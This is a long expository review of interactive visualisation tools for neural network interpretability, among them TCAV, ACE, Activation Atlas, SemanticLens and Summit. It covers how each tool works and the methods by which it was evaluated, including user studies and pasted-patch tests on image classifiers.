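# Interactive visual tools for exploring the concepts inside neural networks, and how they were evaluated

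## Concepts in a network, and the ways a visual tool is tested

Interactive visual tools let people browse what a trained neural network has learned. They compute a summary of the network's inner workings and display it as a map, a graph or a searchable list. They are part of visual analytics, the field that combines automatic analysis with interactive pictures to help people reason about data too complex to read directly. Tools from around 2020 mostly dealt with image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Newer ones deal with language models.

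Neural networks are hard to explore because of their size. GoogLeNet, an image classifier that many of these tools examine, has 22 layers and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million training images. Networks like this have thousands of internal units called channels. Checking how each of 5,000 channels affects each of 1,000 classes would mean looking at five million pairs.

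*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, found that the most common reason for visualising a network was to understand how it makes decisions and what it has learned. People also do it to debug a model, to choose between models, or to teach. Hohman and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. Without one, it is hard to show that a tool increases interpretability.

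### Activations, channels and concepts

A convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers of this period, passes an image, such as a photograph of a zebra, through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new block of numbers. A block 14 positions wide, 14 high and 512 deep holds 100,352 numbers. Each number is an activation, the output of one unit for that image.

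A channel is a slice through the block at a single depth. Its 196 activations come from the same small filter, applied at 196 places in the picture, so they make a coarse map of where the filter responded. If a channel responds to stripes, its map for the zebra photograph has high values over the animal's flank and values near zero over the grass. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" only for a channel's value at one position, while several of the papers about the tools use it for the whole channel.

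A concept is a pattern that people can name and that the network represents somewhere in these numbers, such as stripes, a dog's face or, in a language model, a legal phrase. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) say that a concept is hard to define precisely and list three desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, and mean much the same thing to different people. They should resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be important, meaning that the network needs it to recognise the class correctly. Grass is easy to name in zebra photographs, but it isn't important in this sense if the network recognises zebras just as well without it.

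Concepts do not always match channels one to one. Olah and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and they conclude that single neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Many methods therefore look for a concept in a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channels. A layer's activations for one photograph form a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and a direction is an arrow in that space. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than those of individual neurons. For language models, researchers now get their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features from a very large set.

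### Feature visualisation

To show a channel on screen, a tool needs a picture of what activates it. Feature visualisation generates one, starting from an image of random noise. It feeds the image to the network and computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the chosen activation. It then adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Several tools use the resulting image as the icon for a channel or direction.

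Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation to the simpler method of searching a photo collection for the strongest examples, mainly because optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs that excite a dog-face channel may all contain lawns as well, and a person looking at them cannot tell whether the channel responds to the faces or the lawns.

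Without constraints, optimising an image to make a network respond strongly fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in real photographs. To prevent this, researchers may penalise fine-grained noise, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image before each step so that only robust patterns survive, or draw the image from a separate model of what natural pictures look like. The strongest constraints give the most photorealistic results, but they also make it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the constraints.

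A single image can also mislead because it shows only one facet of what a unit responds to, so a user who sees one icon per channel can easily settle on the wrong name. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which would lead a viewer to name it "top of a dog's head". When they generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so "fur texture" was a better name. Real photographs supported this, as the unit also responded strongly to one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

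### Two-dimensional projection

Activations can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to plot directly, so many tools project them onto a plane. Each image, class or concept becomes a dot, and dots with similar activations are placed close together where possible. The best-known projection methods are t-SNE and UMAP. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for the rest. It then scatters the points on the plane, computes similar probabilities from their distances there, and gradually moves them to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

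A flat map cannot preserve every distance between points in a high-dimensional space. Four points that all lie equally far from one another form a pyramid, and no arrangement on a flat sheet keeps all six distances equal. In a space of hundreds of dimensions there can be hundreds of such points, so a flat map must distort many of their distances. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the gap between two far-apart clusters on its map is a poor guide to their distance in the original space. The user must also choose settings, most importantly roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, a survey of 52 papers on visualisation for machine learning, warn that without proper tuning t-SNE can make people see structure that does not exist.

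### Scoring a concept with TCAV

Pictures and maps suggest which concepts a network represents, but they do not show whether its prediction of a class depends on them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual measure of this dependence, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

The analyst first collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs. For one class, Kim and colleagues found that 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough. The network processes both sets, and each photograph becomes a point in the space of one layer's activations. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, *v*, is an arrow of length one, at right angles to that boundary, that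 points to the striped side.

Next comes the class. For a zebra photograph *x*, the method computes how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the layer's activations moved a tiny step along *v*. The score here is the raw number for the class, before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. The sensitivity is

S(*x*) = gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations · *v*

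where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. With only two activations, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a vector of (0.8, 0.6), S is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. That is positive, so a step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for this photograph.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is above 0. If 40 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive S, the score is 40/50 = 0.8. A photograph with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 10, so a score of 0.8 means that stripes help for most zebras, but it doesn't measure how much they help.

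A score of 0.5 means no effect because vectors trained on random photographs average that score. Any two sets of photographs give a boundary, and so a vector, even when the photographs in each set have nothing in common. Such a vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it flips the sign of every S, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. A single random vector may still score far from 0.5, so an analyst who trained only one vector could have got 0.8 by chance.

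To guard against high scores that arise by chance, Kim and colleagues train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the mean score differs from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test rejected it. With 500 runs, even a small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant, so a concept that passes may still matter little.

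Some of the results that survived were expected, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and of stripes to zebras. Others were less welcome, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender.

To check whether TCAV scores reflect what a network uses, Kim and colleagues built a case where they knew the answer, at least approximately. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network would still do well only if it had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks had used the picture more than the caption. For cucumbers, which one they used more varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results in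 both classes. This is good evidence for the method, but the set-up was artificial, with very few classes and two candidate concepts that had little to do with each other.

Real concepts overlap. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector had picked up something about suits. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a later study of such vectors, calls this entanglement. If the vector for one concept also carries a second, the TCAV score for the first includes the effect of the second, and the mixture can't be detected from the score alone. Kim and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the relative vector. The analyst trains the boundary between, for example, stripes on one side and dots and meshes on the other, so that the score compares related concepts directly.

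### Finding concepts automatically with ACE

TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of. ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues, finds candidate concepts by itself. It cuts photographs of one class into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The experiments used 50 photographs per class and 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, or about 7,250 segments per class. ACE enlarges each segment to the size the network expects, records its activations at one layer, and clusters segments with similar activations. It then drops the outliers from each cluster. Every remaining cluster is a candidate concept, which TCAV scores for the class.

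Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes with the network Inception-V3. For police vans, the lettering and tyres mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. They also pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class.

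ACE outputs unnamed groups of image pieces. People supply names such as "jersey", and Ghorbani and colleagues describe the names in their figures as their own subjective interpretation. Crude segmentation can also return meaningless pieces, and the clustering assumes that pieces with similar activations in the network look alike to people.

### Who the tools are for, and the forms of test

Hohman and colleagues divide the audience for these tools into model developers and builders, model users, and non-experts. Developers design and train networks and want to trace errors to their causes. Model users apply existing networks to their own problems, in fields such as medicine or city planning, and may never alter a network. Non-experts have no prior knowledge of deep learning. A graph of channels that helps a developer can be useless to a non-expert, so a test is most informative when its participants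 match the tool's intended audience.

The papers on these tools use seven forms of test.

| Form of test | What takes place |
|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The tool's authors tell how a user, often an invented one, could reach an insight |
| Expert case study | One or a few real experts use the tool, and the authors report what they did and said |
| Think-aloud session | Participants speak their thoughts while they carry out tasks |
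| Pair analysis | A subject expert and a person who knows the tool work on one task together |
| Rating questionnaire | Participants score statements such as "easy to use", often from 1 to 7 |
| Test of a component | Researchers check one part of the system, such as its clustering, apart from the rest |
| Controlled experiment | Researchers compare people using the tool with people doing the same task without it |

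Reviewers do not always separate case studies from usage scenarios. *Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate visualisations in the humanities, puts both in one category. Case studies still give stronger evidence, because someone other than the tool's builder uses the tool and could find nothing. In a usage scenario, the builder chooses the example, knows where to click and finds the insight.

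Think-aloud sessions and pair analysis both aim to record reasoning as it happens. According to *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, thinking aloud is valuable because it reveals thoughts that an observer could hardly get by watching. But people absorbed in a task fall silent, and a researcher then has to interrupt them. Arias-Hernandez, Kaastra and Fisher (2011), in *Joint Action Theory and Pair Analytics*, designed pair analysis to avoid this problem, since two people working together have to talk anyway. In their pilot study, four aircraft maintenance experts each spent about two hours on a real maintenance question with a visualisation specialist, and nobody needed prompting. Because the specialist operated the software, such a session can show that an expert draws good conclusions from a display, but not that the expert could have produced the display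 alone.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested one component, the concepts that ACE finds, by asking 30 people to pick the odd one out of six images. The participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts, so the clusters are coherent. When participants had to name a concept in one word, though, only a little over half on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. People may therefore agree that images belong together but disagree about what they show. Neither test measured whether a person who browses such clusters ends up with true beliefs about the network.

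Ratings can also miss people's errors. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers saliency maps for the caption networks, which mark the pixels a network's decision depended on, and asked how much the photograph and the caption had each mattered. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. The study had no group working without the maps, so it was not a controlled experiment as the table defines one, but it checked responses against a known answer and so found errors that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

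Papers often combine several forms of evaluation. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes three usage scenarios with an invented non-expert. It also reports think-aloud sessions and seven-point ratings from ten people new to deep learning, and pair-analysis sessions with three doctoral students who had experience of AI research. No participants did the same tasks without the tool.

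That gap is common across visual analytics. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to design and evaluate such systems, attributes the small share of controlled experiments to how difficult they are. Two simple charts are easy to compare because everyone uses them in roughly the same way, but conditions are much harder to hold equal with a full system. Researchers who leave the differences uncontrolled get results that are open to doubt, but controlling them strictly may make the experiment too complicated to run.

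## Activation Atlas: a map of what a layer represents

The Activation Atlas is a map of one layer of an image classifier. It consists of small generated pictures, each standing for a group of similar activations, with related pictures close together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI introduced it in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an interactive article in the online journal Distill. They ran no user study, so all the interpretations of the 2019 maps are their own. They tested some of these interpretations by altering photographs in ways they expected, based on the map, to fool the network.

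Carter and colleagues wanted an overview that earlier displays did not give. Feature visualisations of single channels show too little, because channels mostly act in combination. Carter and colleagues compare channels to letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than words do. A display of the activations for one photograph shows combinations of channels, but only those that the photograph activates.

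### Building the map

Carter and colleagues ran one million photographs, chosen at random from ImageNet's training set, through GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). At each position in a photograph, the activations of all the channels form a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the network has detected in that patch. The researchers kept one vector from each photograph, taken from a random position away from the edges.

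The researchers then used UMAP to project the vectors onto a plane. A million dots would be unreadable, so they laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. They generated a feature visualisation of each average, which is a mixture of channels, and used it as the cell's icon. In some versions, cells that hold more vectors have larger icons.

Carter and colleagues set no fixed number of cells, and in some of their displays the grid gets finer as the user zooms in. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the method, uses 100,000 vectors from mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network. Its 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells, with an average of 250 vectors each.

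The optimisation behind the icons differs slightly from the usual one, which raises the dot product of the image's activations *h* with the target vector *v*. An image can do well on that measure with very large activations that point only roughly the right way. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = (*h* · *v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)ⁿ

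The notebook uses n = 4. Suppose one image's activations point along *v*, and another's are twice as long but at 60 degrees to *v*. Their dot products with *v* are equal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The extra factor leaves the first score unchanged and cuts the second to a sixteenth, so the optimisation favours images whose activations match the mixture of channels in *v*.

Each cell also has a label naming the class it most supports. To choose it, Carter and colleagues compute the same product as TCAV's sensitivity for every activation vector and every class, with the activation vector in place of the concept vector. They then average the product over the cell, keeping its size as well as its sign, whereas TCAV keeps only the sign. This average, called the attribution, estimates how strongly the cell's activations push the network towards a class. In early layers the labels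 can be almost arbitrary, because a texture on its own favours no class consistently.

### What the authors read off it

The top left corner of the mixed4c atlas shows mammal heads. Further down, the icons change to fur, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then to ground without animals, which gradually gives way to beaches and water. The other side has many icons that resemble text, which support classes such as "menu" and "book jacket", and many that resemble people. ImageNet has few classes for people, so these cells support classes for things people use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". The skin colour in the icons hardly varies, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs.

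Atlases of several layers suggest how the network builds its concepts. At mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support "sandbar". At mixed5b, the last layer before the output, single icons combine the two. Carter's 2019 post for Google uses "cabbage" as its example. Icons from the early layers are nonspecific, those from the middle layers look like leaves of any plant, and the last ones show leaves curved into balls.

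These descriptions come from the people who made the pictures. Another viewer might name some icons differently, just as people disagreed about names for ACE's clusters.

### Maps of one class, and of two

The whole atlas is too crowded to show how the network recognises one class. One remedy is to fade each icon according to its attribution to that class. For "fireboat", this leaves three groups visible at layer mixed4d: windows, cranes and water. The window icons support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the water helps tell the two classes apart. Carter and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand.

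The other remedy, the class activation atlas, removes the unrelated vectors and projects the rest again. t-SNE worked better than UMAP for this. The user has to decide which vectors count as related. One rule keeps those that support the chosen class more than any other class. For "snorkel", this would drop vectors for the fish that often appear with snorkellers, since they may support a fish class more. Another rule keeps every vector with a large attribution to "snorkel", whatever else it supports.

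To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plot the difference between the attributions horizontally and use t-SNE to group similar icons vertically. An icon at the far right then supports one class much more than the other. They looked in these plots for icons that seemed out of place:

- **"Snorkel" and "scuba diver".** On the scuba side was a round, shiny, metallic icon that strongly supported "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.
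- **"Grey whale" and "great white shark".** On the shark side was an icon resembling a baseball. They concluded that one detector responds both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth.
- **"Frying pan" and "wok".** On the wok side were noodles. They suspected that the training photographs showed noodles more often in woks than in frying pans.

In OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Schubert, two members of the team, distinguish the noodle case from the others. The network reuses a detector when it treats a baseball as a shark's mouth. Noodles do accompany woks, but they do not make a pan a wok. Olah and Schubert compare the noodle case to errors of fairness and bias, where a model also relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer.

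### Pasting patches into photographs

Each of these readings implies a prediction. If the network treats a baseball as evidence for a shark, then pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should make "great white shark" more likely. When Carter and colleagues tried this, a small baseball changed the network's top answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Because they tested the reading by changing the input and recording the output, the result does not depend on anyone's impression of an icon.

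They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches switched the prediction to the target class in about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the most effective of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph. The lower rate is a fairer estimate of what a single patch does, because the higher one counts the best of several attempts. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches were not just covering up evidence for the original class. OpenAI's summary gives a rate of 45% for noodles, and up to 93% for some patches that exploit a reused detector.

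The tests show that the map's makers used it to find real weaknesses they had not known to look for, but they do not confirm every part of the explanations. The baseball patch shows that a baseball can make the network answer "shark", but the reason could be something other than the likeness between stitching and teeth. Pasting in balls without red stitching would test this more directly. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they state that some comparisons reveal no such patches. Without a count of those comparisons, we can't tell how often a surprising icon points to a real weakness.

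Carter and colleagues also expected that a more systematic search would find such patches more effectively. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) built a search that runs without a person, described in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. It reproduced pasted-patch failures from earlier papers and found hundreds of others in an ImageNet classifier. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that the same search found working patches for all nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet networks that its authors knew of. It also reports that such attacks are much easier between related classes. The atlas comparisons used related classes, so their success rates would probably not carry over to unrelated pairs. Someone who only wants a list of weaknesses can use the automatic search and no longer needs the atlas.

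### Where an atlas can mislead

A flat map can place unlike vectors in the same cell, and the atlas then averages them. For example, with two channels, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and the icon shows an image that activates both channels equally. The network may never produce that mixture for any real photograph, but its icon looks as reliable as the others.

A clustering method such as k-means would reduce this problem, because it groups vectors by their distances in the original space. Carter and colleagues tried three such methods and rejected them, mainly because the pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. The grid also makes zooming possible. However, a picture that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily represent the layer more accurately.

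The layout can also suggest relations that the network may not have. On the map of mixed4c, Carter and colleagues traced a path along which the number of people in the icons seems to grow from one to a crowd. They warn that they drew such paths on the flat map afterwards and do not know how the paths run in the original space. Sometimes projection produces no structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models of single cells, reports that a UMAP projection of feature directions gave only shapeless clouds. The directions were almost all at right angles to one another, and so nearly all equally far apart, which left no neighbourhoods for the map to preserve. The author instead drew a graph of features that were active together.

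Rare concepts may not appear on the map. Suppose a concept appears in one photograph in 10,000 and covers a tenth of the positions in that photograph. About 100 of a million photographs will contain it, and because the method keeps one position from each photograph, about 10 vectors will show it. The notebook draws a cell only if it holds more than 10 vectors, so this concept would probably get no icon even if all its vectors landed in one cell. If they landed among vectors for more common concepts, the averaging would hide them. The notebook also moves the most outlying points inward to the map's border, where they share cells with less unusual ones. A blank area therefore does not show that the network lacks a concept, which is a serious limit for anyone searching for unusual failures.

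Carter and colleagues list further limits:

- The map can change a great deal with the settings of the projection, and cells of the wrong size can hide important features in the averages.
- The atlas shows only mixtures of channels that occurred in the sample, so it gives little help in thinking about new combinations.
- Similar features land in unrelated places on the maps of two layers.
- Maps of two slightly different networks are just as hard to compare, so a developer learns little from an atlas made before a change and another made after it. They call the atlases "inadequate" for helping researchers improve models step by step.

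Later maps have kept the projection and added safeguards. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) introduced DinoVision, an interactive UMAP map of 32,000 concepts from the vision network DINOv2. The paper advises caution about the large-scale clusters, and users can display links between concepts that often occur together. These links do not depend on the layout. Researchers also still make atlases of the 2019 kind. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) adapts them to networks that analyse tissue images, and comes with an interactive viewer. It presents the atlases as a way to expose the visual concepts a network relies on, not as explanations of the network's mechanism.

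### Concept atlases for a single prediction

An atlas of a whole layer cannot explain why the network assigned a particular photograph its class. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use the name "concept atlas" for a display that tries to explain this. Their method starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network as points. Each unit divides its points among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has 10 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 7.5 and 2.5 points. The points that reach the pixels form a heat map of the photograph. Achtibat and colleagues add a filter that lets points pass through only one chosen channel of a layer, so the heat map shows which parts of the photograph mattered through that channel.

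For the concept atlas, the researchers divide the photograph into small regions, add up each channel's points in each one, and label the region with the channel that has the most. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, channels they named "red spot" and "black eyes" had the most points at the head, and two "dots" channels did over most of the upper body. To show what a channel stands for, the tool displays photographs in which it contributed most to a prediction, because those that activate it most may show something the network does not use. The researchers still choose the names themselves. The display needs no projection, so it has no false neighbours, but it treats each channel as one concept, which is not always true.

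With the same method, Achtibat and colleagues traced the class "safe" partly to channels that respond to a watermark. They switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and concluded that the watermark helped the network but did not decide the answer. One of these channels also supported "whistle", "mop" and several other classes whose photographs had similar watermarks. But for pumas, the same channel detected whiskers, so removing it everywhere could harm correct predictions.

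The user study tested the explanations but not the atlas. The researchers trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the photographs. For each of five explanation methods, 25 online workers judged whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Recognised the border's influence when it was there | Correctly ruled it out when it was not |
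|---|---|---|
| Heat maps per channel, with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The last two methods give a single heat map per prediction. Guessing would score 50%. The workers who saw integrated gradients scored lowest but were the most confident. Those who saw the new explanations scored highest but found them the least clear, so ranking the methods by how clear workers said they were would have given the wrong order.

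### SemanticLens: searching a map of neurons

Many of the same researchers later built a tool that people can search with words. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe each neuron (here a whole channel) by the photographs that activate it most, cropped to the part that matters. They run the crops through Mobile-CLIP, a separate network that places pictures and texts with similar meanings close together, and average the resulting vectors. In their ImageNet experiments, 30 crops per neuron were enough. When a user types "watermark", the tool converts the word into the same kind of vector and finds the neurons with the most similar vectors. A UMAP map gives an overview of the neurons. Fraunhofer HHI, the institute behind the tool, offers a live demonstration online.

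Each point on this map is a neuron, unlike in the 2019 atlas. Distances reflect Mobile-CLIP's measure of similarity, which may differ from the studied network's. For example, Dreyer and colleagues note that stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish are similar in meaning but may serve quite different purposes in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. This map also has the averaging problem. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars gets a vector somewhere between the two, so a search for either may miss it. To flag such neurons, Dreyer and colleagues compute a score for how much a neuron's example pictures split into dissimilar groups.

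A search for "person" in ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, found neurons for hijabs and for dark skin, and the network used the latter to recognise steel drums. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees, carts and Indian people. Neurons that matched the spurious concepts contributed to the prediction.

They tested this reading by generating pictures that contained only the spurious features. They measured how well the network's "ox" score separated these from real photographs of oxen, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With one spurious feature at a time, the separation stayed above 0.98. With all three together, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. So the background raises the score, but the score was still usually higher for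 real oxen.

In a second test, Dreyer and colleagues searched a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found neurons for red skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining the network on cleaned data with artificial plasters, rulers and similar marks added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But when they gave non-melanoma images a reddish tint, accuracy still fell by more than 20% in the network with the neurons removed. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. Some of the dependence on red skin must therefore have lain outside the neurons they had identified, so removing those neurons alone left most of the problem in place.

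Dreyer and colleagues also recruited more than 218 online workers for 15-minute tasks. The workers judged how clear, similar and mixed the example pictures were, and their judgements correlated at above 0.74 with the scores the tool computes. None used the tool to search or audit a network.

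## Summit: a graph of features for each class

Summit shows how the concepts in one layer of a network combine into those of the next, which an activation atlas can't do because it covers one layer at a time. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this browser-based tool displays a class attribution graph, which shows the channels that matter most for the class and the strongest connections between them. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) at Georgia Tech introduced the tool in a paper also called *Summit*. They examined InceptionV1, the same network as the 2019 atlas, but used all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs instead of a random sample. The graph spans nine layers, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b at the end.

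### Choosing the channels

For each photograph, Summit summarizes each channel by the largest value on its activation map. Hohman and colleagues used the maximum instead of the mean because averaging can dampen the response of a relevant channel. For example, a car wheel in one corner of a photograph activates a wheel channel at only a few positions.

Summit then selects the channels that are strongly active for that photograph. It divides each channel's maximum by the sum of all the maxima in the layer, sorts the channels from largest to smallest, and keeps them in that order until their shares add up to a set percentage, so the number kept can vary between photographs. Taking a fixed number from each layer, such as the top five, would add four weak channels when a photograph strongly excites only one, and would lose fifteen when it excites twenty about equally.

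Suppose a layer has five channels with maxima of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 20, and the cut is 80%. Summit keeps two channels:

| Channel | Largest activation | Share of total | Running total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| B | 6 | 30% | 80% | Yes |
| C | 2 | 10% | 90% | No |
| D | 1 | 5% | 95% | No |
| E | 1 | 5% | 100% | No |

Summit keeps a layer's strongest channels up to 3% of the total activation, rather than 3% of the channels. In a layer of 512 channels with equal maximum activations, it would keep 15. Hohman and colleagues found that a few channels usually have much larger maximums than the rest, so Summit usually keeps fewer.

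The paper gives two versions of the rule. The formula keeps channels while the running total stays at or below the cut, which gives A and B here. The written description keeps adding channels until the total exceeds the cut, which would include C. The difference could matter at a 3% cut. If one channel held 4% of a layer's total, the formula would keep no channels for that photograph, while the written description would keep that one.

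Finally, Summit measures each channel's importance for a class by counting the photographs of that class in which the channel passed the cut.

### Connecting the layers

The counts show which channels respond to a class, but not how the channels of one layer feed those of the next. In a convolutional layer, the map of channel *j* is a sum of smaller maps, one for each channel of the layer before:

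*Y*ⱼ = *X*₁ ∗ *K*₁ⱼ + *X*₂ ∗ *K*₂ⱼ + …

Here *X*₁ is the map of the first earlier channel, *K*₁ⱼ is the slice of the filter that connects it to channel *j*, and ∗ stands for convolution, which slides the slice across the map and adds up the products at each position. Each term is what one earlier channel adds to the later one. Summit takes the largest value in a term as the earlier channel's influence. For each photograph, it records the five earlier channels with the most influence on each later channel, then counts how often each pair is recorded across the class. If "scales" is among the five strongest inputs to another channel in 700 photographs, the connection between them has a weight of 700.

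Hohman and colleagues chose the largest value because, for recognising objects, how strongly a dog's ear shows up seems to matter more than how many ears there are. The choice has a cost, because the largest value may come from a place where the later channel does not respond at all. Take two earlier channels and two places in the picture:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
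| Earlier channel A adds | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Earlier channel B adds | −9 | 4 | 4 |
| Later channel's total | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Summit would rank A above B, even though the later channel responds only at place 2, where B supplies four fifths of the total. The rule also hides inhibition, because an earlier channel that lowers a later one everywhere has no positive value in its term and so will hardly ever be among the top five. The lines in a Summit graph therefore show earlier channels exciting later ones, and a user can't see from them whether the network rules out a class by suppressing something.

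The channels and connections form one graph per class, with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections. To reduce the graph to a readable size, Summit ranks the channels with personalised PageRank, a version of an algorithm for ranking web pages. The algorithm simulates a walker who moves from channel to channel along the connections, takes the heavier ones more often, and occasionally jumps to a new starting point. The more time the walker spends at a channel, the higher its score. "Personalised" means that the jumps favour channels with high counts for the class. A channel can therefore score highly because of its connections as well as its own activation. Before the walk starts, Summit divides the counts in each layer by the layer's highest count, because the first and last layers have only one neighbouring layer and their channels would otherwise score too low.

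After 100 iterations, Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, which together account for up to 7.5% of the layer's total score. Hohman and colleagues chose the 3% and 7.5% cuts after looking at how the values were distributed. They report that changing such settings made little difference when there were many photographs, but give no figures. Preparing all 1,000 classes took less than a day on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

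### Three linked views

Summit's screen has a map of the classes, a list of the classes, and the graph of the selected class. Clicking a class in the map or the list shows its graph.

Each dot on the map is a class, and UMAP places classes close together if they have similar channel counts. The user can switch between the nine layers and watch the dots move. Each layer's map starts from the layout of the one before, so a large movement suggests that the network represents the class differently in the two layers.

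The list ranks the other classes by their similarity to the selected one. Summit computes similarity from the counts themselves, so a user can check whether two neighbouring dots really are similar. The list also shows the network's accuracy on each class and a small chart of the probabilities the network assigned. A developer can sort by accuracy to see the least accurate classes first.

The graph has one row per layer, with mixed5b at the top. Each channel appears as its feature visualisation, which is larger for channels with higher counts, and thicker lines mark stronger connections. When the user points at a channel, Summit highlights its connections and shows the ten patches of photographs that excite it most. It also shows four more feature visualisations of the channel, generated to differ from one another. A slider hides the less important channels.

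Hohman and colleagues also draw conclusions from a graph's shape. At mixed5a, the second-to-last layer, the graph for "strawberry" has a few large channels and the graph for "drum" has many small ones. They infer that the network already has specific strawberry detectors by that layer but has to combine several detectors to represent a drum.

### What the authors found

Hohman and colleagues, who built Summit, describe five scenarios from their own use of it. They chose the classes and named the channels themselves.

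The first example concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 recognises accurately. The early layers of its graph contain no channels for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appear at mixed4d, in the middle of the network, and respond to the fish's body, not to its eyes, face or fins. A channel labelled "hands holding fish" draws on others labelled "scales", "person" and "fish". Most of the photographs of tench in ImageNet show a person holding the fish. The Summit paper concludes that the network represents a tench by combining people detectors with detectors for a brown, scaly body, and describes this as surprising. Other researchers later examined the same class in a second network with a tool called ConceptExtract.

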